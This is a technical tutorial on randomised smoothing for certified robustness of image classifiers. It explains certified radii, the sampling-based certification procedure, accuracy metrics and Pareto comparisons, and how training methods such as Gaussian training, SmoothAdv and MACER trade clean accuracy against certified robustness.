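# Clean accuracy versus certified robustness in smoothed classifiers: how to trace, plot and compare the trade-off

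## How a smoothed classifier is certified and scored

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary image classifier into one whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the image. A neural network labels many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. One can calculate the certified radius from the size of the majority. This is the distance within which no change to the image alters the answer. Classifiers with larger certified radii usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. To compare training methods on this trade-off, one has to measure accuracy and robustness on the same classifier, and both measurements come from a sampling procedure that has its own settings.

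An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker chooses to cause an error. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an adversarial example as an input that lies within a small distance of a normal input but receives a different label. They illustrate it with a photograph of a panda, which a network labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. Designers have proposed many defences, but most resisted the attacks known at the time and then failed against later ones, a cycle that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) trace through several rounds in *Position*. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation below a stated size, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. Size here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel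 values, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

### The guarantee

The network that labels each noisy copy is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise surrounds the input x:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

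The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input coordinate, and it is the same for every input. The guarantee holds for any f, but g is accurate only if f classifies noisy images correctly. Developers therefore usually train f on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ, which is called Gaussian training.

Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most likely label on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its label for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

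R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and about 2.33 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Earlier work proved guarantees of this kind with smaller radii.

Most papers use a simpler form. The runner-up can have at most the probability that the top label leaves over, so one may replace p_B with 1 − p_A, which gives

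R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This radius is never larger than the two-class one, and it can be much smaller. With p_A = 0.80 and p_B = 0.05, the two-class form gives 1.24σ and the simple form 0.84σ. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, the two-class form gives 0.36σ, but the simple form certifies no radius because it needs p_A above one half. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, explain that the simple form is still used because it needs a statistical bound on only one probability. The two-class form needs bounds on all the labels at once, and the standard correction divides the permitted error by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on the ImageNet photograph collection. Delattre and colleagues reduce this correction by pooling the unlikely labels. Cohen and colleagues had another reason to use the simple form. In their experience, most of the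 probability missing from the top label falls on one runner-up, so 1 − p_A is a reasonable estimate of p_B.

The proof rests on a worst case. Suppose that p_A is all one knows about f. When an attacker moves the input by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves along with it, and part of the cloud leaves the region where f answers A. How much leaves depends on the shape of that region. Points far along the direction of δ become more probable after the move, and points far back become less probable. The region that loses the most therefore consists of the points furthest back: everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, placed so that it holds exactly p_A of the original cloud. Such a region is a half-space, and the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, label A keeps a probability of

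Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, reach the same radius by a shorter route. They show that Φ⁻¹ of any label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so a label that starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) cannot sink to zero, the value for an even split, in less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

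Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because some base classifier could have a half-space for its region. An actual network may be robust beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which g gives the same label everywhere but the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, which is still the usual one, goes as follows for an input x.

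1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x, usually 100, run f on each, and take the most frequent label as a guess at the top label.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count the number k to which f gives the guessed label. This n is the certification budget, usually 100,000.
3. Compute a lower bound L on the probability of the guessed label, such that L exceeds the true value with a chance of at most α. This α is the failure probability, usually 0.001.
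4. If L is above one half, return the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label may have won the first count partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would then inflate the estimate. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because the guessed label then seldom reaches one half, so the procedure usually abstains. The chance of returning a false certificate for an input is at most α.

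The standard choice for step 3 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines it as the smallest probability p for which the chance of k or more hits in n draws is above α. It is the tightest bound that uses no extra randomness, but it is slightly too conservative, and Voráček gives a randomised version that corrects this.

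Suppose σ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, and 990 of the 1,000 copies receive the guessed label. The chance of 990 or more hits is exactly 0.001 when p is about 0.976, so L ≈ 0.976. Then Φ⁻¹(0.976) ≈ 1.98, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.98 ≈ 0.99. If p_A were known to equal the observed share, 0.990, the radius would be 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The uncertainty from the small sample therefore reduces the radius by 0.17, and a larger n would recover most of that. For a shift of 0.5, which is smaller than the certified radius, the half-space formula gives the label a probability of at least Φ(1.98 − 1) ≈ 0.84.

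With 540 votes out of 1,000, the same procedure abstains because L falls below one half, even though the label has a majority in the sample. At these settings, a label needs at least 550 votes for any certificate.

At the other end, suppose that all n copies receive the same label. The chance of that outcome is pⁿ when the true probability is p, and it equals α at p = α^(1/n). The lower bound can never exceed this value, so the largest radius the procedure can return is

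R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the ceiling is about 3.8σ. The ceiling applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer for every image, whose true radius is infinite. It rises very slowly with more sampling. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples that all receive the same label, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million. Sampling is already the slow part of certification. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on one graphics card for each image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, or about 42 hours for its 10,000 test images.

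The count in step 2 must include every noisy copy drawn. Some systems discard the copies on which the network is unsure and report the shares among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting such a share into the usual formula can produce a false certificate. If a filter keeps one copy in ten and nine-tenths of those kept agree, the share is 0.9, but the probability that a copy is both kept and agrees is only 0.09, and the proof relies on that probability. In their simplest counterexample, the formula gives a radius of 0.19 although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Operations that transform each copy and discard none are safe because they can be treated as part of f. For instance, the baseline in *RRISE* (2026) clips noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 before passing them to the network.

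### From certificates to scores

A certificate guarantees that the predicted label is constant, but not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that returns one fixed label with probability 0.75 on every input. Its predictions are all certified, but they are usually wrong. Common scores therefore compare each certified label with the true label, as the following example with four test images shows.

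| Image | Outcome | Returned radius | Radius that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | correct | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | abstains | none | 0 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining, which here is 2 of 4, or 50%. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0.5, only the first image qualifies, so certified accuracy is 25%. Clean accuracy is certified accuracy at r = 0.

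The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of the last column, (0.99 + 0.30 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.32. In *MACER*, a paper on training f to maximise the radius directly, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) adopted ACR because two classifiers are hard to rank when neither has the higher certified accuracy at every r. They note that ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the example, certified accuracy is 50% up to a radius of 0.30 and 25% from there to 0.99, so the area is 0.15 + 0.17 ≈ 0.32. ACR has since drawn serious criticism. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any ACR if the certification budget is large enough.

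Clean accuracy is the accuracy of the voting classifier g, not that of f on the clean image or of an ordinary network that sees each image once, without noise. In an input space with thousands of dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies lie close to x, so f's prediction at x has almost no effect on the vote, and f can be right where g is wrong. *RRISE* correctly computes its baseline's certified accuracy from the smoothed prediction and stores the base model's prediction on the clean image for analysis. A curve that starts with an ordinary network's accuracy at radius 0 and continues with smoothed values mixes results from two different classifiers.

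Abstentions count as errors and can be a large share of them. Salman and colleagues measured how often certification abstained on CIFAR-10 for the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. The rate was 8.0% for the classifier with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 29.5% for the best one at radii of 1.0 and above. The second classifier must have had σ = 1.00, the only noise level in the set whose ceiling on the certified radius is above 2. Clean accuracy at that noise level was 47%, so wrong labels probably made up only about a quarter of the test set. Certification abstained on the other images because no label had a clear majority.

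Measured accuracy also depends on which procedure produced the labels. Cohen and colleagues have a procedure for predicting without a radius that takes less computation and tests only whether the leading label beats the runner-up. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, it was correct on 69% of images, against 67% for certification at radius 0. Some of that difference may come from images where the right label leads with less than half of the votes, since prediction can accept those labels and certification in its usual form cannot. Clean accuracy here means the certification figure.

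Certified accuracy is an estimate, since each certificate may be false with probability up to α. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. Cohen and colleagues derived a lower bound on certified accuracy that accounts for these errors and found it almost indistinguishable from the uncorrected estimate.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

The table gives Cohen and colleagues' published results for CIFAR-10. The four classifiers use the same network design and Gaussian training but differ in σ. The last column follows from the ceiling formula.

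| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 3.81 |

The zeros result from the ceiling on the certified radius. With σ = 0.12, no image can have a certified radius of 0.5, however well the network performs.

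Smoothed classifiers can be compared by plotting each as a point, with clean accuracy on one axis and certified accuracy at a chosen radius on the other. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of classifiers that no other classifier in the comparison dominates.

At a radius of 0.5, the classifiers with σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 have (clean, certified) accuracies of (83, 0), (77, 42), (66, 43) and (47, 34). The classifier with σ = 0.50 dominates the one with σ = 1.00 because both its accuracies are higher. No classifier dominates σ = 0.50. Moving to σ = 0.25, for example, gains eleven points of clean accuracy but loses one point of certified accuracy. The frontier therefore consists of σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50. Dominance does not rank these three against each other, and σ = 0.12, which certifies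 nothing at this radius, is on the frontier only because of its high clean accuracy.

Which classifiers are on the frontier also changes with the radius. At 1.0 the classifier with σ = 0.25 drops out, because the one with σ = 0.12 has the same certified accuracy, 0%, and higher clean accuracy. At 1.5 the classifier with σ = 1.00 comes back, with 14% certified accuracy against 8% for σ = 0.50. The frontier also depends on which classifiers are compared. Zhai and colleagues trained the same kind of network with their own method at σ = 0.25 and reached 81% clean accuracy and 59% certified accuracy at 0.5. At that radius, their classifier dominates all of the original four except σ = 0.12, which stays on the frontier because its clean accuracy is two points higher.

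## Why larger certified radii usually cost clean accuracy

One can enlarge the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by raising the noise level σ, or by keeping σ fixed and training the base classifier to give the same label to more of the noisy copies of each image. Both usually lower clean accuracy. More noise moves the copies further from the original image, into regions where other labels apply. A training loss that rewards agreement among the copies tends to help images that the classifier already gets right and harm the others.

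### The cost of more noise

Noise does not reduce clean accuracy if the boundary between two classes is flat. If x lies at distance t from such a boundary, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(t/σ). This is above one half for every σ, so smoothing changes no label. The certified radius is t, the full distance to the boundary.

Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line and the other class occupies everything outside it. A noisy copy of the centre stays inside the interval with probability 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, which falls as σ grows. The table compares the centre with a point of the other class that lies 3 units from the boundary. The radii assume that p_A is known exactly, but they are capped at the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify.

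| σ | Correct label's probability at the centre | Certified radius at the centre | Certified radius of the distant point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99994 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.85 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.48 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none | 3.01 |

The distant point needs a large σ because the ceiling limits its certified radius to 0.95 at σ = 0.25. The centre of the interval needs a small σ because at σ = 1.5 its vote goes to the wrong class. No other point in the interval does better, so at that σ the smoothed classifier never returns the interval's correct class. Because a single σ would have to serve both points, some methods, such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), choose the noise for each input.

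As σ grows, the range of points that get the interval's label shrinks slowly at first and then quickly. At σ = 1, the smoothed classifier still assigns that label from −0.93 to 0.93. At σ = 1.4, the range is only about −0.48 to 0.48, and at σ = 1.48 it disappears.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) studies this shrinking in more dimensions and proves that any bounded decision region, meaning the set of inputs that receive one label, shrinks once σ is large enough. For a ball of radius 1 with two classes, the region vanishes at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions, 0.184 in 30 and 0.141 in 50. The threshold falls because a noisy copy typically lands about σ√d away from x in d dimensions, so the ball's label loses its majority when σ√d reaches the ball's radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the limit for a ball of radius 1 would be about 0.018.

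Regions that extend to infinity in some directions can still recede, though they do not vanish. Mohapatra and colleagues found that the tip of a cone retreats by a distance proportional to σ. With two classes, the half-space is the only such region that does not recede. Narrow cones also yield smaller certificates. In 25 dimensions, a point on a cone's axis could reach a certified radius of 0.84 times its distance to the boundary when the half-angle was 80°, but only 0.49 times when it was 10°.

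Networks that work at σ = 0.25 or above must therefore have regions that are far larger than a ball of radius 1 and even reach beyond the set of possible images. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that a class whose region lies entirely within the range of valid pixel values has no certifiable points at σ = 0.708 or above. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 1.00 nevertheless has 47% clean accuracy, so training on noisy images must have pushed its regions outwards.

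### Why noisy training does not remove this cost

In principle, the base classifier can compensate for the shrinking. In the interval example with σ = 1.5, if f gives the interval's label to every point from −1.25 to 1.25, the vote changes almost exactly at −1 and 1. Clean accuracy is then perfect again, but the certified radius at the centre is only 0.36.

Gaussian training rewards f for labelling each noisy copy correctly, whereas clean accuracy depends only on which label wins the vote. Mohapatra and colleagues show the conflict with a construction on a line. To illustrate it with specific values, suppose half of the data belong to class A and lie at 0, while class B has 40% of the data at −1 and the remaining 10% at 9. Let σ = 2.

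- The base classifier that labels the most noisy copies correctly assigns A between −1.39 and 5.12. It is right on 64.3% of the copies. At −1, however, only 42% of the copies receive label B, so the smoothed classifier gets that whole group wrong and has a clean accuracy of 60%.
- A base classifier that assigns A between −0.5 and 4.5 is right on 63.3% of the copies. The correct label wins at all three places, so clean accuracy is 100%.

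In this example, gaining one percentage point of accuracy on noisy copies lowers clean accuracy by forty points. The noise makes the groups at −1 and 0 overlap, and the first base classifier assigns the overlap to the class of the heavier group, at 0. This gives a certified radius at 0 of 1.36, compared with 0.44 for the second base classifier.

Smoothing affects real classes just as unequally. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven levels of Gaussian noise and recorded the accuracy of the worst and best of the ten classes. The last column below shows the share of images labelled correctly, calculated by dividing the average certified radius by the mean radius of the correctly labelled images.

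| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius of correct images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.56 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 47% |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 1.40 | 27% |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 | 18% |

As σ increases, radii keep growing on the images still classified correctly, but there are fewer of these images, and the classifier misses most images in some classes. Accuracy on cats was poor at every noise level, falling from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00. Training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class at σ = 1.00 from 22% to 28%, still 46 points below the best class.

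Smoothing lowers accuracy much more when the network wasn't trained on noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images. Before smoothing, its worst class had 78% accuracy on clean images. At σ = 0.25, more than three-quarters of the classes fell to 0%. At σ = 0.5, the best class had 98% accuracy and most others had 0%, because the network gave nearly every noisy image the same label. Training with Gaussian noise prevents most of this loss, and the clean-accuracy column shows how much remains.

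Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, asked which labellings of the training set a classifier can still fit after training with noise. They model the classifier as a weighted vote among the training images. When it classifies a training image, that image's own vote has weight 1, and the vote of another image at distance D has weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ is the noise level. They prove that the classifier can fit any labelling until σ passes a critical value. Some labellings then become impossible, beginning with those in which one image has a different label from all its neighbours. For example, ten neighbours at distance D outvote such an image once σ exceeds 0.47D.

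Under the theorem, accuracy can fall but need not, because the assignments that the classifier can no longer fit may not include the true one. The theorem may also rule out few assignments, if any, at the usual noise levels. For example, with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and σ = 1, the classifier can still fit every assignment if any two images are at least 4.65 apart.

Gao and colleagues tested smoothed networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, German traffic signs and the handwritten digits of MNIST, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On all four datasets, clean accuracy fell steadily as σ grew. It also fell on the training images, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed, so overfitting cannot explain the loss. They then gave the MNIST images random labels and repeated the training 30 times. Without noise, the network memorised all the labels every time. With noise,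 its training accuracy dropped further at each higher σ, and smoothing lowered it again. Random labels are the worst case for smoothing because an image's label is unrelated to its neighbours' labels. Real classes can tolerate more noise because they form clusters.

### The cost of training for agreement

Robust training methods change the votes without changing σ. Sun and colleagues measured this change by recording the share of noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image that the base classifier labels correctly. This share equals p_A when the correct label is the most likely one. They compared Gaussian training with several robust methods, including CAT-RS, which applies different losses to easy and hard images.

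Their certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 quantify the shift. To certify a radius r, the lower bound on p_A, the top class's share of the vote under noise, must reach Φ(r/σ).

| Correct label's probability at least | Gaussian training | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (radius 0) | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| 0.69 (radius 0.25) | 57.6% | 56.8% |
| 0.84 (radius 0.5) | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| 0.977 (radius 1.0) | 23.7% | 38.5% |
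| 0.9987 (radius 1.5) | 9.4% | 27.1% |

With Gaussian training, the correct label has a probability between 0.50 and 0.84 on 23.0% of the images, so it wins without a large majority. With CAT-RS, this share falls to 11.8%, while the share above 0.84 rises by 4.8 points and the share below 0.50, where images count as errors, rises by 6.4 points. These are net changes, and individual images may have moved either way. At σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the other robust methods also left more images with a probability near one and more with a probability near zero than Gaussian training did.

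The radius formula helps explain the shift. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0.50 to 0.78. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.30 to 0.45 adds nothing, because the image remains misclassified. Improving the prediction on an image that the classifier currently gets wrong therefore does little to reduce a loss built around the radius.

Some losses also reward agreement on a wrong label. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) adds a penalty for differences between predictions on noisy copies of the same image. The penalty is smallest when all copies receive the same prediction, right or wrong; only the ordinary classification loss favours the correct label. If 45% of the copies are classified correctly and 55% receive the same wrong label, the network can reduce the penalty by switching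 the 45% to the wrong label. When Jeong and Shin set the penalty's weight to 40 on MNIST with σ = 1.0, the classifier's certified accuracy was 11.3% at every radius up to 2.5, about what it would get by labelling every image as the same digit.

Sun and colleagues looked for the same bias in the training signal. For networks trained at σ = 0.5, they compared easy and hard images by the average size of the gradient, which determines how strongly an image changes the network's weights. An image is easy if the base classifier labels more than half of its noisy copies correctly, and hard if it labels fewer than half correctly. The ratio of average gradient size on easy images to that on hard images was 0.45 for Gaussian training, 0.78 for consistency regularisation, 0.99 for SmoothMix (which trains on mixtures of images), 1.00 for the adversarial training of Salman and colleagues, and 4.28 for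 CAT-RS.

All four robust methods thus gave easy images more relative weight than Gaussian training did, and all four had lower clean accuracy. However, the size of the ratio does not predict how much clean accuracy drops. SmoothMix and adversarial training have nearly equal ratios, but their clean accuracies are 60.6% and 65.3%. CAT-RS has by far the highest ratio, yet its clean accuracy of 62.3% is higher than SmoothMix's.

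A more direct test suggests that neglect of hard images is only part of the cause. Sun and colleagues modified Gaussian training to discard, partway through, the training images on which the base classifier was still mostly wrong. At σ = 0.25, this removed 9% of the training set. Clean accuracy went from 81.3% to 81.2%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 50.0% to 53.7%. At σ = 0.5, it removed 20%, and clean accuracy was 68.4%, against 68.7% for their main Gaussian baseline. Clean accuracy dropped clearly only at σ = 1.0, from 51.5% to 46.8%, where the method removed 42% of the training set.

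Another modification kept all the images but replaced random noise with noise chosen to mislead the network. At σ = 0.25, it lowered clean accuracy to 76.7% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 55.6%. So at the lower noise levels, ignoring the hardest training images barely reduced clean accuracy, and most of the loss came from the harder noise on the images that remained.

### Is the cost inevitable?

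Papers on smoothing, including Jeong and Shin's, often cite two theoretical works for the claim that robustness and accuracy conflict. One of them, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), constructs a task with one reliable feature and many weak ones. For example, the reliable feature might have the same sign as the label, +1 or −1, on 95% of inputs, while each of 10,000 weak features is a normal variable with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. Averaging the weak features gives the right label with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can reverse all their means, which makes the average almost always wrong. The same attack hardly changes the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

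No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high accuracy under attack in this example. The reliable feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those. The attack makes an ordinary input, where the reliable feature is right, look exactly like one of them, so the classifier follows the weak features to the wrong class at least four-fifths of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. The original example limits the change to each feature separately. In the ℓ2 norm, the attack has size 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, and the same conflict arises at that size if the reliable feature takes the values ±10.

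*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example, in which the label alternates every ε units along a line. The correct classifier has 100% clean accuracy, but a shift of ε can change its answer at any point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is unaffected by shifts but is right only half the time.

By contrast, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that accuracy and robustness do not conflict if the classes are far enough apart. If any two points from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is right on every input and remains right under every perturbation smaller than r.

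These results are compatible because they concern different data. The classes overlap in the first example and touch in the second, so neither meets the theorem's condition. For photographs, the condition is plausible at commonly used radii, since a change of ℓ2 size 1.0 is too small to turn a picture of a cat into one of a ship. If it holds, the true labels do not require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness at those radii, so the accuracy losses measured on CIFAR-10 must come from learning, smoothing or the certificate.

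Learning is probably one source of the trade-off. The theorem assumes that the location of every point in each class is known, but a network has to infer this from a finite training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. It studies networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate, not smoothed classifiers, so it supports the point only by analogy.

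The certificate also contributes to the trade-off because it can understate the true radius. In the interval example with the widened base classifier, an attacker has to move the centre by about 1 to change the vote, but the certified radius is 0.36. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the known limits of smoothing come mainly from gaps of this kind. The standard certificate uses only p_A, so it doesn't account for how the boundary curves. They propose probing the base classifier with several noise distributions during certification while still using one for the vote. The labels stay the same, so the larger radius doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

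Ettedgui and colleagues also tested how often the standard certificate could be improved. They used CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise drawn evenly from a ball instead of Gaussian noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, slightly enlarging the ball raised the probability of the label. They prove that this cannot happen where the standard certificate is already the best possible. Their method can approximate the perfect certificate to any precision, but the general proof needs a number of noise distributions that grows exponentially with the dimension. For images, the result is therefore only an argument that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable in principle.

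Certified radii can sometimes grow without lowering clean accuracy. On MNIST at σ = 0.25, Jeong and Shin's consistency regularisation raised clean accuracy from 99.2% to 99.5% and certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 93.3% to 96.4%. The gain in clean accuracy is only 30 images in 10,000 and comes from single runs, but two more runs with extra noisy copies of each image gave 99.5% and 99.4%. Gaussian training alone had misclassified fewer than 1% of the images, so there were hardly any hard images to get wrong in exchange for larger radii on the others.

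With more noise, the regularisation again lowered clean accuracy on the same digits. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.9%, while certified accuracy at radius 1.75 rose from 43.6% to 62.9%. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell from 96.4% to 92.5%, while certified accuracy at radius 2.5 rose from 10.8% to 26.8%.

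## Training settings that move a classifier along the trade-off

To trace the trade-off for one training method, an experimenter trains the same network several times, changing one setting between runs. In Gaussian training, this setting is σ. The robust methods have a second setting, usually the weight on a penalty or the strength of an attack.

These methods use the probabilities that the network computes before it picks a label. Let F_c(x) be the probability for class c, so that f(x) is the class with the largest F_c(x). For each image x, training draws m noise vectors z₁, …, z_m from N(0, σ²I), and F̄(x) is the average of F over the m noisy copies x + zᵢ. Several methods use F̄ in place of the vote count, because a small change in the network's weights changes F̄ slightly but usually changes no votes, which leaves the vote count with a gradient of zero. In the published experiments, m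 is between 1 and 16, while certification uses 100,000 copies.

### Gaussian training

Gaussian training minimises the average cross-entropy of the noisy copies,

(1/m) Σᵢ −log F_y(x + zᵢ),

where y is the true label. The cross-entropy of one copy is 0 if the true label has probability 1 and 0.69 if it has probability one half, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Usually m = 1, and each pass through the training set draws new noise.

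Only σ moves the classifier along the trade-off here. Each value of σ needs its own training run, because training and certification normally use the same σ.

### Stability training

Li, Chen and colleagues proposed stability training for smoothed classifiers in 2019. As Jeong and Shin write it, the loss is

−log F_y(x) + λ · CE(F(x), F(x + z)),

where CE is the cross-entropy between the prediction on the clean image and the prediction on a noisy copy. The network has to classify the clean image correctly and give the noisy copy a similar prediction.

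The weight λ is a poor control. At λ = 0 the loss contains no noise, so lowering λ moves training toward an ordinary network, which performs poorly when smoothed, rather than toward Gaussian training. Raising λ soon makes training fail. On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin found that every λ of 5 or more gave about 10% certified accuracy at all radii up to the largest that can be certified, the same as always predicting one label. At σ = 1.0, λ = 2 was enough to reduce clean accuracy to 17%. At the lower noise levels, raising λ from 1 to 2 changed clean accuracy by less than one point. Jeong and Shin attribute the failures to requiring the network to perform well on both clean and noisy images, although smoothing needs only the noisy ones.

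### SmoothAdv

SmoothAdv, the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues, uses an attack to shift each training image, then trains the classifier on noisy copies of the shifted image.

1. Draw m noise vectors.
2. Starting from x, take T gradient steps that increase −log F̄_y(x′). After each step, pull x′ back to within a distance ε of x. Call the result x̂.
3. Update the network's weights to reduce the average cross-entropy of the copies x̂ + zᵢ, with the same noise vectors as in step 2.

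The attack takes the logarithm of the average probability, not the average of the logarithms. Suppose the true label has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. Lowering 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average of the logarithmic losses by 1.15, but it lowers the average probability F̄_y only from 0.5 to 0.455, which raises −log F̄_y by 0.09. If the attack averaged the logarithms, it could raise its objective substantially by lowering a probability that was already low. Salman and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the logarithms and found it ineffective.

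The attack radius ε controls the trade-off. Salman and colleagues found that a larger ε lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. In Jeong and Shin's evaluation on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a model with ε = 1 had 64.4% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.75, while a model with ε of about 2 had 53.1% and 24.0%. The two models also differed in m (8 and 2), so ε may not account for the whole difference. The certified radius can exceed ε, as it did for some inputs to the model with ε = 1.

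Salman and colleagues searched over four values of ε, four of σ, four of m, five of T and two attack algorithms. A full grid would have 640 combinations. Varying only ε makes a sweep manageable and easier to interpret. Jeong and Shin raise ε from zero to its target over the first ten epochs (passes through the training set), and this warm-up should be the same in every run.

### MACER

MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, puts an estimate of the certified radius into the loss:

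−log F̄_y(x) + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0),

where ξ = Φ⁻¹(F̄_y(x)) − Φ⁻¹(the largest F̄_c(x) among the other classes). The quantity σξ/2 is the two-class certified radius with average probabilities in place of vote shares. The radius penalty applies only when F̄ ranks the true label first. Other images contribute only the cross-entropy.

With σ = 0.25 and the published settings λ = 12 and γ = 8, an image for which F̄ is 0.90 for the true label and 0.05 for the runner-up has ξ ≈ 2.93 and an estimated radius of 0.37. Its penalty is 1.5 × 5.07 ≈ 7.6, while its cross-entropy is only 0.11. Training on an image that the network already gets right is therefore almost entirely about enlarging the radius.

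The main control is λ. Zhai and colleagues found that raising it lowers clean accuracy and increases certified accuracy at large radii. The margin cap γ has a weaker effect of the same kind. Once ξ reaches γ, a larger radius does not reduce the loss further. The cap prevents exploding gradients, since the slope of Φ⁻¹ rises from about 2.5 at a probability of 0.5 to about 297 at 0.999. At γ = 8 the cap corresponds to an estimated radius of 4σ, just above the maximum of 3.8σ that certification can return. A much smaller γ would cut off radii that certification could otherwise confirm.

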